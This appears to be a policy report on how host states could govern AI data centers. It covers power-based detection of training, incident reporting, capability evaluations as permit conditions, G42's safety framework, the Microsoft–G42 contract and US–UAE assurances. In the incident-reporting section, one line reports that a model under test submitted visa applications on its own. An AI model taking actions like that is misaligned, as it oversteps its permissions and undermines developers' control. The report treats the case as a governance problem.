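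*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports the most detailed test so far, which used a single chip. The researchers put a current probe on an Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces while it ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on previously unseen models. They then tried four ways a dishonest operator might disguise training as inference. An improved detector still caught at least 99% of the training runs under three of the disguises, but did worse against the fourth.

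The researchers stress that this method does not rely on the operator's cooperation, unlike the chip's own power readings, which an operator can fake. A host would still have to get the probe into the building. Most of the useful signal lay below about 20 kilohertz, which takes at least 40,000 readings a second to capture. An ordinary commercial meter takes one about every 15 minutes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tries to detect training from the power draw of a whole data center by searching for a repeating signal whose frequency drifts slowly over time. It tests the method on simulated data, without real measurements.

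False alarms could make such a detector burdensome to use. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study had measured how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as training. Suppose a site runs 1,000 jobs, ten of which are training runs, and the detector wrongly flags 3% of the rest. The host would get about 30 false alarms along with the ten real cases. Repeated readings over several weeks would remove many of them, unless the same program triggered a false alarm every time.

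Even a perfect detector would cover only one site. A customer can divide its work among several providers or countries, and no state can detect training abroad the way seismometers detect foreign nuclear tests. Within its own territory, a host could combine several methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes repeating some of the declared work on physically secured chips to see whether the results match. Inspectors would then compare the total declared computing with the amount estimated from power meter readings, and any large difference would point to undeclared work. The customer would have to hand over its code and data so the work could be repeated, which a developer of closed models would resist.

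### Incident reports

A host will notice a cyberattack on one of its hospitals, though it may not learn that an AI model was involved. It cannot observe accidents in a developer's own tests. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the first action of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, to one such accident. A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. The task force told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

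A reporting duty that covered only models in service would have missed the visa case. A host could instead require providers to send it a copy of any incident report they send to their home government, on the same day. The same wording would apply to American and Chinese companies, although either government could forbid its companies to share the reports. A sample safety policy by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sets reporting deadlines based on an incident's severity, and a host could copy those deadlines.

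The host would discover only some of the incidents that companies hid. If it discovered one in ten, a fine would deter a company from hiding an incident only if it were more than ten times what reporting the incident would cost the company.

### An evaluation condition from application to refusal

Suppose a host's operating permit for a 100 MW site bars anyone from serving a frontier model there until an approved evaluator has tested how much the model helps a novice make a known biological weapon. The operator accepts this term on behalf of all its customers when it applies for the permit. Each customer then declares the model it wants to serve and supplies a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if even one weight changes.

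The host has to decide who does the testing. It could accept the developer's own results, which costs little but provides no independent check. It could set up a government institute, if it can hire enough biologists and AI specialists. Or it could approve private evaluators and let the developer pay them, but they may be lenient with a company that could hire them again.

The evaluator also needs more access than an ordinary user has. If a model refuses to discuss pathogens, the evaluator learns about its safeguards but not what it could do without them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies, cites OpenAI's judgment that versions of its deep research system without safeguards were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. A developer might provide such a version on its own servers, under supervision,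 without handing over the weights. An American developer might also want the US government's approval first.

The host also needs a threshold, and the companies' own thresholds differ. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that gives meaningful help to people with basic relevant training, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI and looks for extra expected harm "at severe scale". G42's threshold refers to a person with only introductory biology experience, and the passage METR quotes gives no baseline. A model could cross one of these thresholds but not another, so the permit has to define both the user's level of expertise and the baseline.

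The test itself might be a trial in which 30 novices plan a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task with the model, and another 30 do it with only a search engine. Say 40% succeed with the model and 20% without it. The standard error of that difference is:

√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 30 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.115

The 95% range for the true difference then runs from about −3 to +43 percentage points, so the model may be very dangerous or make no difference. With 150 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would narrow to between 10 and 30 points, but recruiting and scoring 300 people would probably take more than four weeks, the most time outside evaluators have recently had. The permit therefore has to say who has the burden of proof. After an unclear result, the model would be barred from the data center if the developer must show that it is safe, but allowed if the host must show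 that it is dangerous.

If a model crosses the threshold, the host could give the developer a month to add safeguards before deciding whether to refuse it. OpenAI's policy similarly allows it to release a "High" model once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. After the month, the evaluator would try to break the developer's safeguards, and if it succeeded, the host would refuse the model and order the operator not to run it. The permit should let the host enforce that order by fining the operator or evicting the customer, because cutting the site's power would also punish every other tenant.

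After approving a model, the host has to check that it is the one in use. The fingerprint helps only if someone can read the weights on the machines serving customers. If no one can, the host could rerun a sample of answers on secured chips, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests for checking that declared models produced particular outputs. Developers also update their models often, so the permit has to specify how large a change requires a new test.

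It is unclear whether any state has required a model evaluation as a condition of granting land, power or planning permission. METR's comparison cites rules from the European Union and California, but they apply to developers, not data center sites. An unpublished lease or power contract could contain such a condition.

### Models from abroad and models anyone can run

After a refusal, the developer can still serve the host's citizens from a neighboring country. The host's reporting requirement for large training runs also doesn't cover models trained elsewhere, however much computing they used. To close both gaps, a host would have to regulate sales to its own users as well as activity in its data centers, as the European Union does with its evaluation duty.

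Open-weight models are easier for a host to test but harder to control. To test a closed American model, the host needs the developer's cooperation, but if the model fails, the developer can fix it, add safeguards or withdraw it. With an open Chinese model, the host's evaluator can download the weights and test them without asking anyone, and can remove the safeguards to see what the model can do. But if the model fails, the developer cannot recall the copies. The host can forbid local data centers to run it, but must then detect whether customers are running it on machines they rent, where they install their own software.

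A host that applies the same condition to American and Chinese providers will find a closed American model harder to test and a refusal of an open-weight Chinese model harder to enforce. The difference comes from whether the company releases the model's weights, not from its nationality. A refusal of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 would also be hard to enforce, and a closed Chinese model would also be hard to test.

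Open-weight models also affect the threshold. If the comparison group in a trial may use a capable open model, a closed model of similar ability would appear to add no danger, because the novices without it would do just as well. OpenAI's 2021 baseline and Google DeepMind's baseline without generative AI avoid this problem. But a host that adopted either baseline could refuse a closed model while its residents downloaded an equally dangerous open one.

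METR's sample policy exempts a model from its weight-protection measures if a more capable open-weight model is available, since a thief could download the better model instead. A host could save operators money by including this exemption in its security rules. But if the host applied it to evaluations, every model weaker than the best open-weight model would go untested, even if that open-weight model was itself dangerous.

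If whoever runs a model has to test it, that can be a local company with no biologists and no contact with the developer. The host could spare such companies the expense by testing each major open model once and publishing a list of the versions that local data centers may run. A customer could still retrain an approved model until it behaved differently. Retraining would change the model's fingerprint, but someone would have to check the fingerprint to notice.

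### G42's Frontier AI Safety Framework

G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, is an example of a company in a host state that has adopted a safety framework. It signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and published its framework in February 2025, with help from METR and SaferAI (G42, 2025). The framework sets conditions for G42's own models.

G42's framework has two initial thresholds, one for biology and one for offensive cybersecurity. A model reaches the biology threshold if it could help a person with only introductory experience develop a biological weapon, or help design new ones with much greater potential for damage. The February announcement also mentioned risks from autonomous decision-making, but G42's online summary lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as potential additions. If a model approaches a threshold, G42 promises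 to add safeguards, change the system's behavior or limit its deployment.

G42 uses four levels of safeguards against misuse and four levels of security against theft. At the second misuse level, it monitors use in real time and filters prompts, and at the third it adds adversarial testing and a phased release. Security level 1 covers models that pose so little risk that G42 might publish their weights, while level 3 requires encryption and the consent of several people for access. A host could write the security scale into its permits, for example by requiring level 3 for any model above a certain capability, whoever owns it.

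Four G42 officers, including its general counsel, made up the board that oversees the framework. The company also promised a yearly outside review. According to the passage METR quotes, that review checks whether the framework is adequate by industry standards, but the February announcement says it will "ensure compliance". A reviewer could find the framework adequate without examining any models to see whether G42 complies with it.

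G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (October 2025) still described outside audits in the future tense, eight months after the company published its policy. By then G42 had renamed the oversight body the Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee. METR's December 2025 comparison gives version numbers for several other companies' policies but lists no new version of G42's.

One part of G42's policy applies to foreign developers. Before G42 buys AI from an outside vendor, the vendor has to answer more than forty questions about legal compliance, training data, bias testing and other subjects. G42's committees can stop the purchase if the risk is too high or if they don't have enough information to judge it. This gives G42, as a large customer, some influence over its suppliers. But the checklist is for AI that G42 buys, and the report does not extend it to companies that rent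 space in G42's data centers. Under the 2024 agreement between G42 and Microsoft, Microsoft has the right to audit G42.

G42 has also launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, which measures the dangers of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. A host government could use such a tool to screen open-weight models without their developers' help. It would be less suitable for deciding which companies get a permit, because G42 does business with several firms that would apply.

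### Reusing audits promised to Washington

An outside audit covers the developer's whole organization, most of which is beyond the host's reach. Instead of arranging its own audit, a host could accept one that someone else had already ordered. In September 2026, the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates they agreed on in December. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent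 board committee review their compliance by the same date.

The simplest condition a host could set is that a provider hand over the auditor's report. This would cost the provider far less than the $5 million a year assumed earlier for a separate audit. Washington would have little reason to object to an audit it had asked for, though it might object to a foreign government reading the results.

But the host might wait a long time, because the companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor but, as Stan points out, the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The audit may also not cover everything the host needs. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the technical controls are meant to monitor whether models stay aligned in critical areas and to keep them from getting into digital systems "in unexpected ways". That would interest a country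 whose networks might be affected, but it does not show whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. The host would have to ask for tests of that separately.

The accord also leaves out many of the companies a host would deal with. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which own or operate much of the world's AI computing, are not among the six, and neither is any Chinese company. The twelve safety policies METR lists include some from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates but none from China.

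California law gives a host information that is less thorough but more dependable. Senate Bill 53, a 2025 act that METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes how far outside evaluators were involved. A host can read these documents without anyone's permission. Developers have a legal duty to publish them, whereas a company can abandon the White House accord.

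A host could treat both blocs alike by specifying what the audit must cover and accepting a report from any qualified auditor, regardless of who ordered it. An American signatory could then submit the report it was already having prepared, with any missing tests added. A Chinese developer would probably have to pay for a full audit and find an auditor that both the host and Beijing would accept.

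## The 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42

In April 2024, ten months before G42 published its safety framework, Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42. The two companies also signed a contract, which Microsoft can enforce, on how G42 would guard and use American technology. The contract covers computing in a host state, but most of its known terms bind G42, the host state's own company.

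G42 is a holding company founded in 2018. Its chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (Lim 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*). A term that binds G42 therefore comes close to binding the Emirati government, although the government is not a party to the contract.

### How G42 left its Chinese partners

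Until late 2023, G42 worked with both American and Chinese companies. It did business with OpenAI and Microsoft, held stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, and used servers and other data center equipment from Huawei. In December 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had said the company would phase out buying Huawei hardware. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao told the Financial Times.

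Xiao made that promise four months before Microsoft invested, so the demand predates Microsoft's contract. It probably came from Washington. Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes On AI Firm G42's China Fund* (2024) refers to a secret 2023 deal between G42 and the Biden administration, and suggests that G42's later handling of its Chinese holdings may have violated the spirit of that deal.

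On January 3, 2024, Congress added a public threat when Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to consider putting G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List. Exporters need a license to supply controlled goods to organizations on that list. In his letter, Gallagher alleged that Xiao was affiliated with a network of companies that supported China's military and its human rights abuses (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024). He asked for a detailed explanation by February 2 if the department decided against listing any of them.

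A listing could have cut G42 off from Nvidia's chips. On January 11, G42 denied alleged ties to the Chinese government and its military industry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). A month later, Xiao said G42 had sold all its Chinese investments and no longer needed a physical presence in China, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024). Gallagher welcomed the sale.

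It is less clear that Gallagher's letter caused it. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, the most detailed outside account of the case, reports that a senior G42 representative later said the company had "willingly" sold its stakes in ByteDance and two other Chinese technology firms in November 2023, before Gallagher wrote. The report's American researchers visited the Emirates in late 2024 and interviewed officials and executives on both sides. The Emirati government paid travel costs for some of the delegation, but did not fund the research.

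In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over the management of G42's China fund, which had stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both G42 and Lunate, and CSIS considers the transfer more of a reorganization than a true divestment.

G42's break with Huawei seems to have gone further. A company representative told CSIS researchers that G42 had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though one representative admitted that much of it had already depreciated considerably. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment. Both companies had an interest in making these claims, but Microsoft also had a reason to check, because its export licenses were at stake. CSIS found it odd that Beijing raised no public objection, since it has retaliated against other countries for similar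 steps, and suggests that the Chinese and Emirati governments may have had a quiet understanding.

Washington may have distrusted G42 for reasons beyond its investments and servers. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by Senate Banking Democrats, cites press reports that US intelligence officials had caught G42 providing technology that China used to improve its missiles. The report is a partisan attack on the Trump family's dealings with the Emirates, and the intelligence behind the claim is not public.

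### What the two companies signed

Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The companies also promised to support a $1 billion fund for developers. In its announcement, Microsoft said that an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" governed the partnership's security.

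The agreement is a private contract between two companies, which wrote it in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Each company has to give security assurances to its own government. The contract served in place of an agreement between the two states, which had no direct agreement on transfers of AI technology in May 2024, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key U.S. chips and AI technology abroad* (2024).

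In a November 2025 post, Microsoft said the agreement holds both companies to American standards or stricter ones. These cover building and network security, technology exports, data handling, responsible AI and customer screening. The post did not mention Emirati standards. The companies have not published the agreement's text, so the more specific terms in the table come from executives and press reports.

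| Term | Who demanded it | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Huawei equipment | Washington, before Microsoft invested | G42 |
| Get Microsoft's permission before sharing its technology with other governments or militaries | Not public; Microsoft decides | G42 |
| Do not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance | Not public | G42 |
| Let Microsoft audit how G42 uses the technology | Not public; Microsoft holds the right | G42 |
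| Check who customers are, and keep Chinese firms from training models | Probably Washington, through Microsoft | G42 |
| Obey American rules as they change | Probably Washington, through Microsoft | G42 |
| Protect model weights in a later phase | Washington and Microsoft | Both companies, on terms unsettled in 2024 |

The surveillance ban is the only one of these terms aimed mainly at protecting the public. G42 reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter, an Emirati firm implicated in hacking journalists and activists, so there was reason for concern. CSIS describes both the ban and the permission rule as reported terms. If the reports are right, an American supplier made the host country's leading AI company accept a rule that protects the public. The people it protects are not parties to the contract and probably could not enforce it.

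TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* describes Microsoft's right to audit G42, which Microsoft can use to look for breaches. But some kinds of surveillance would be hard to detect. G42 says it encrypts data on its Azure-based government cloud so that foreign governments cannot read it. If Microsoft's auditors cannot read the data either, they could see that a ministry was using a lot of computing but not whether it was analyzing traffic or tracking dissidents.

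The customer checks went further than American law required at the time, because US regulators had proposed a similar duty but had not enacted it. Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* reports that in 2024 G42 screened customers, workers and visitors, and barred Chinese nationals from working at the data centers. The company also monitored computing use for changes that might mean a customer was building a model large enough to raise national security concerns. An Emirati regulator that wanted reports of large training runs could ask G42 for the same data.

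The duty to follow American rules as they change is the most open-ended of the known terms. Congress or the Commerce Department can add to G42's obligations without a change to the contract or Abu Dhabi's approval. G42 accepted this knowingly. Talal Al Kaissi, who handles the company's AI partnerships, called working with American companies a "strategic commercial decision" and said G42 would have to meet the requirements of its partners and the US government.

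Smith told Reuters that a second phase of the deal could include exporting model weights, with the Commerce Department's approval. The companies had not yet worked out how to protect the weights. No one could encrypt them while a model was running, and Smith thought promising methods were at least a year away. One alternative was a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data center with restricted access. Microsoft would keep ownership of its technology even in data centers that G42 had built.

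By November 2025, Microsoft was using chips in the Emirates to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Running a model on those chips normally requires loading its weights onto machines in the country, where they would be under Microsoft's control rather than G42's. Microsoft does not mention the second phase in its post.

### How Microsoft can punish a breach

Microsoft can impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it does not have to rely on Emirati courts. If G42 let a Chinese company train a model on Microsoft's machines, Microsoft could seek a penalty in London and, if it won, try to seize G42's assets in any of the many countries that enforce such awards. The US government could also refuse further chips. Neither step would need the host state's consent, even though the breach took place on its territory. Microsoft has not described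 any penalty that G42 could impose on it.

It is unclear how strictly Microsoft would use this power. Microsoft owns part of G42 and has a seat on its board, so a large fine on G42 would hurt Microsoft's own investment, and news of a breach could endanger its export licenses. It would be tempted to settle a small violation quietly, though hiding a serious one from the Commerce Department would be much riskier.

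Outsiders cannot judge how well the agreement has worked. The public record does not show how large the penalties are, how the agreement defines surveillance, how often Microsoft audits G42 or who sees the results. It also does not show whether Microsoft has refused G42 permission to share technology or found it in breach. Smith called the provisions for Raimondo's approval "informal", adding that it was clear enough whether she approved of something.

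The CSIS researchers toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and its subsidiary Khazna had built for Microsoft. G42 said the site had more than a hundred security and privacy controls from an American government standard. The researchers found these controls consistent with ordinary commercial practice but could not fully verify them. They also doubted that commercial security would be enough, because companies design it mainly to stop criminals and protect privacy, and a state trying to steal model weights could have far more resources.

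### The objections in Congress

In June 2024, White House technology adviser Tarun Chhabra called the deal a "positive development" because it replaced Huawei with Microsoft. Several Republicans in Congress wanted stricter terms. Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in May that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing from the executive branch, and said he feared Chinese espionage.

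On July 10, McCaul and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, wrote to the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. In the letter, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), they asked for an intelligence assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and military before any technology went to G42. They wrote that the second phase would need much stronger safeguards than the first. The chairmen also noted that the Emirati president had recently discussed AI cooperation in Beijing.

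They did not ask Sullivan to cancel the partnership. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party said in its *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024) that the deal could be "very positive for America" but might open a back door to China. It noted that Microsoft had pledged to wind down G42's Chinese investments, but warned that "the devil is in the details". Bloomberg had reported the transfer to Lunate three days earlier.

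Microsoft says that while drafting the agreement it consulted members and staff from both parties in the House and Senate, as well as ministries in both countries, and made changes in response. This is consistent with McCaul's complaint, which was about the executive branch, and his letter with Moolenaar mentions "numerous productive conversations" with Microsoft. But Microsoft has not said what it changed, or at whose request. Members of Congress had a chance to shape a contract about data centers in Abu Dhabi, and their main concern was keeping the technology from China.

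### The chips that followed

The US government approved an early export license in September 2024, according to a source in Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal*. The license covered a site that Microsoft operated itself, and required the company to keep out anyone who worked for an organization based in China, was from another country under an American arms embargo, or was on the Entity List. People from the embargoed countries also could not use the chips to train models. Washington set these conditions and applied them directly to the American provider.

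Under licenses from the Biden administration, Microsoft accumulated chips in the Emirates equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's A100s, an older model used as a unit of measurement. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved newer GB300 chips equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. Microsoft says the licenses came with updated and stringent safeguards.

These quantities were small compared with the buildings. In late 2024, G42 and Khazna were building three data centers for Microsoft, two of 30 megawatts and one of 100. By the CSIS estimates for each site, they could hold about 80,000 to 90,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 has roughly 3.2 times the rated speed of an A100, so the two sets of licenses together come to:

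(21,500 + 60,400) ÷ 3.2 ≈ 25,600 H100s

That is less than a third of what the three sites could hold. Abu Dhabi could supply buildings and power faster than the US government was approving chips for the sites.

In his May 2025 testimony to Congress, *Winning the AI Race*, Smith supported security standards for data centers abroad but opposed limits on the number of chips. That policy would have suited Microsoft, which had already built a system to meet such standards.

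G42 had to wait longer for chips of its own. In October 2025 the US government approved exports to the Emirates only for American companies, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. The next month, two years after it began dismantling its Chinese ties, G42 received permission to buy about 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a July 2026 rule as loosening controls on the Emirates, but the rule gives G42 only nine months to become an American company, according to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026).

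### What Abu Dhabi gained

Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the Emirates between 2023 and 2029. That includes the $1.5 billion stake in G42, more than $10 billion on data centers and other capital costs, and about $3.6 billion on local operations and the cost of goods sold. Some of the money will go back to American suppliers to pay for chips. Microsoft has also promised to teach AI skills to a million people in the Emirates by the end of 2027.

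The Emirates also gained a partner for expansion abroad. In March 2024, G42 had announced a data center project in Kenya, which Microsoft joined in May. G42 executives told the CSIS researchers that they had originally wanted only a partnership, and that the Kenyan plan had helped persuade Microsoft to invest. By their account, Microsoft also needed the projects that G42 could offer.

In March 2025 the Abu Dhabi government signed a multi-year agreement with Microsoft and Core42, a G42 company, for a cloud system to run public services (Department of Government Enablement, 2025). This is the clearest case of an Emirati condition on an American provider. Emirati law generally requires companies to store and process health data within the country, and it also bars other sensitive data from leaving. Microsoft adapted its service to win customers bound by these rules. G42 says its encryption also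 keeps the data unreadable if American or Chinese authorities demand it.

The UAE got this condition because it had customers that Microsoft wanted and a law that made those customers hard to serve from abroad. The same approach might work for requiring model evaluations. A health ministry could refuse to buy any AI service whose model had not passed a specified test, whether the model came from Microsoft or Alibaba. There is no public sign that Abu Dhabi asked Microsoft for anything like this.

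In February 2025, G42, Microsoft and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence founded the Responsible AI Future Foundation in Abu Dhabi. It studies the technical and ethical aspects of responsible AI and develops frameworks for the Middle East and the Global South that account for cultural differences. A regulator could make compliance with one of these frameworks a permit condition. Microsoft says the foundation does research and promotes standards, and mentions no power to inspect a data center or refuse a model.

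G42 gave up its old Huawei servers for the partnership and also took on compliance requirements. "Our costs are too high at the moment due to compliance," one executive told the CSIS researchers, adding that G42 was losing customers to companies without such strict controls. The executive wanted the United States to standardize the requirements and apply them worldwide, which would have removed G42's disadvantage but left Washington to write the rules.

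### What influence remained

Abu Dhabi could still offer Microsoft fast construction, since Khazna planned to build the 100-megawatt site in 15 to 18 months. Based on the Carnegie researchers' figures for the United States, a six-month delay across all three sites would have cost about $565 million (1.6 × $353 million). On that basis, Microsoft could have afforded even an expensive safety evaluation. But G42 was asking Washington for chips at the same time, and a dispute with Microsoft would have risked its main way of getting them.

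G42 could look for other American partners. Its executives wanted to build 10 to 100 times as much capacity as the Microsoft agreement covered, and hinted that they would turn to others if Microsoft could not fill the buildings fast enough. G42 also worked with the American chip companies Cerebras and Qualcomm. These options helped G42 bargain over prices and schedules, but did little to reduce the US government's leverage over it, because American export controls also cover those companies.

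The Emirates remained freer to deal with China than G42 was. In February 2024, the state-owned telecom company e& signed a new agreement with Huawei that covered work on e&'s data centers. As of 2021, e& also owned 40% of Khazna, which builds Microsoft's sites. Emirati non-oil trade with China was worth $82 billion in 2023, and one senior Emirati strategist told CSIS that a complete break was "anathema". The government could therefore still set terms for Chinese companies in telecoms or ordinary cloud services. But no Chinese developer was training models at the data centers under the Microsoft agreement, so the government could not impose a test on one there.

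China's continued interest also gave Abu Dhabi some influence over Washington. Huawei was telling Emirati officials that slow American licensing proved the United States unreliable, and it was a top sponsor of Dubai's main technology fair in October 2024. Emirati officials told the CSIS researchers that they had been willing to break with Chinese AI mostly because they thought American technology was ahead. If that lead disappeared, they might turn back to China.

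Carrying out that threat would be harder than in 2023. Microsoft officials said that approving their chips would "lock" the Emirates into American technology, because changing cloud systems is expensive. CSIS was skeptical, since large AI companies have the engineers to move and some already use several clouds. But G42 would also have to replace the equipment it had scrapped, and Huawei could not supply enough advanced chips for data centers on the scale G42 wanted. American officials can see these difficulties too, so Abu Dhabi's threat is weaker than it was before G42 removed its Huawei servers.

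## What Washington and Abu Dhabi promised each other

Microsoft's contract with G42 served in place of an AI agreement between the American and Emirati governments, which had none. Since 2025 the two have dealt with each other more directly, through a framework, a declaration and an American export rule. All three rely on assurances, which are formal promises about how a state or company will use, protect or transfer technology.

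The simplest assurance comes from a company. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a Bureau of Industry and Security rule published in the Federal Register in July 2026, mentions one that lets an exporter ship certain software or technology without a license. The exporter must first get a written promise that covers, among other things, where products made with that software or technology will go. A government can give an assurance in an agreement that binds it under international law, or in a political statement that no court would enforce.

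A political promise can still work if the side making it needs something every year that the other side controls. A host that lets chips leak to China might receive no more of them, so it has a reason to keep its word without a treaty. But this protects only the side that can stop deliveries. The host needs written protection, and the Emirates once obtained some.

### The nuclear agreement of 2009

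In 2008 the Emirati government announced that it wanted nuclear power but would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, since either process can yield material for a bomb. American and Emirati officials signed a cooperation agreement in January 2009, then reopened the text, mainly to add an explicit ban on both activities. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009) reprints the final version, signed that May. Testimony in *Senate Hearing 111-331* stressed that the ban was "not merely a pledge". President Obama told Congress that it turned an Emirati policy into a legal obligation to the United States, and that no American partner had previously accepted such an obligation in an agreement of this type.

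Congress had until October 17 to block the nuclear cooperation agreement. In *U.S.-UAE Nuclear Cooperation*, Stein reported lingering concerns about the UAE's human rights record, lax export controls and relationship with Iran, but thought Congress was unlikely to vote against the agreement. It took effect on December 17, when the two governments exchanged diplomatic notes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program* (2009).

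The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, checks compliance. If it stops, the American government can send its own inspectors, with access to all the places and data they need to account for the material. The Emirates may turn down individual inspectors, but not unreasonably. Washington refused to license any nuclear exports under the agreement until the Emirates accepted the Additional Protocol, which allows inspections at short notice. The Emirates brought it into force on December 20, 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*.

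If either government seriously breaks its main duties, the other can stop cooperating, demand back what it supplied and end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The government that takes anything back must pay its market value. It must also consider whether the breach was deliberate and, if not, try to give the other side time to repair it. Both governments have these rights, but in practice the rights protect Washington more, because most of the fuel and equipment was expected to go from the United States to the Emirates.

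The Emirates obtained three promises in return. Washington must "endeavor" to take necessary and feasible steps to ensure a reliable supply of nuclear fuel, which obliges it to try but does not guarantee the supply. It may not seek a commercial advantage by withholding consent to activities such as storing or reprocessing the material. It also confirmed that the Emirates' terms would be no less favorable than those it gave any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons.

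If the United States later allowed Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium, the clause would let the Emirates ask for full details of the Saudi terms. The American government would have to provide them as far as its laws and its agreement with Riyadh allowed. The Emirates could then ask for talks on amending their own agreement, but they would have to honor the ban until both governments agreed to change it. Washington had given Egypt a similar clause in 1981.

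The agreement left the Emirates free to buy reactors from other countries, and in January 2010 they chose a South Korean company, KEPCO, to build four. In AI, by contrast, Abu Dhabi has had no supplier outside the United States that could fill its data centers.

### From a published price to a negotiated one

Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to other countries, including the Emirates, because it feared that China would get the chips through intermediaries, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025).

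In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have limited American companies' computing abroad and sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule aimed to give access to companies and countries willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations". It also gave governments a reason to offer assurances. The White House said in a summary at the time that a middle-tier country, such as the Emirates, could double its quota from about 50,000 advanced chips to about 100,000 by signing an arrangement that aligned its export controls and technology security with Washington's.

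The Bureau of Industry and Security gave exporters 120 days, until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and two days later President Trump was in Abu Dhabi.

Abu Dhabi had good reason to welcome the withdrawal of the diffusion rule, because it wanted far more than 100,000 chips. Fortune reported that week that American officials were considering letting the country buy over a million, and that it was unclear which security conditions they would attach. But the rule had offered the same public terms to any government in the middle tier, and without it the Emirates had to negotiate their own.

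The United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025. According to the White House, the Emirates promised to align their national security regulations further with American ones, including protections against diversion (the passing of chips to unauthorized users). They also promised to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. Most countries that want data centers offer the provider a discount, but the Emirates also agreed to support data centers in a competing location.

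In return, the partnership permits sales of up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, according to TNW. This ceiling does not oblige the American government to approve any particular shipment or Nvidia to deliver one. The 35,000 chips that G42 received permission to buy in November 2025 were 7% of the yearly ceiling.

The two governments announced the framework together with a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 is building. The first large project on the campus is Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI. In January 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the first chip deliveries would bring 200 megawatts of the cluster into operation, which is 4% of the campus's planned capacity.

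The size of the campus makes the missing supply promise expensive. Suppose each chip uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. Then the campus needs:

5,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 2 kilowatts = 2.5 million chips

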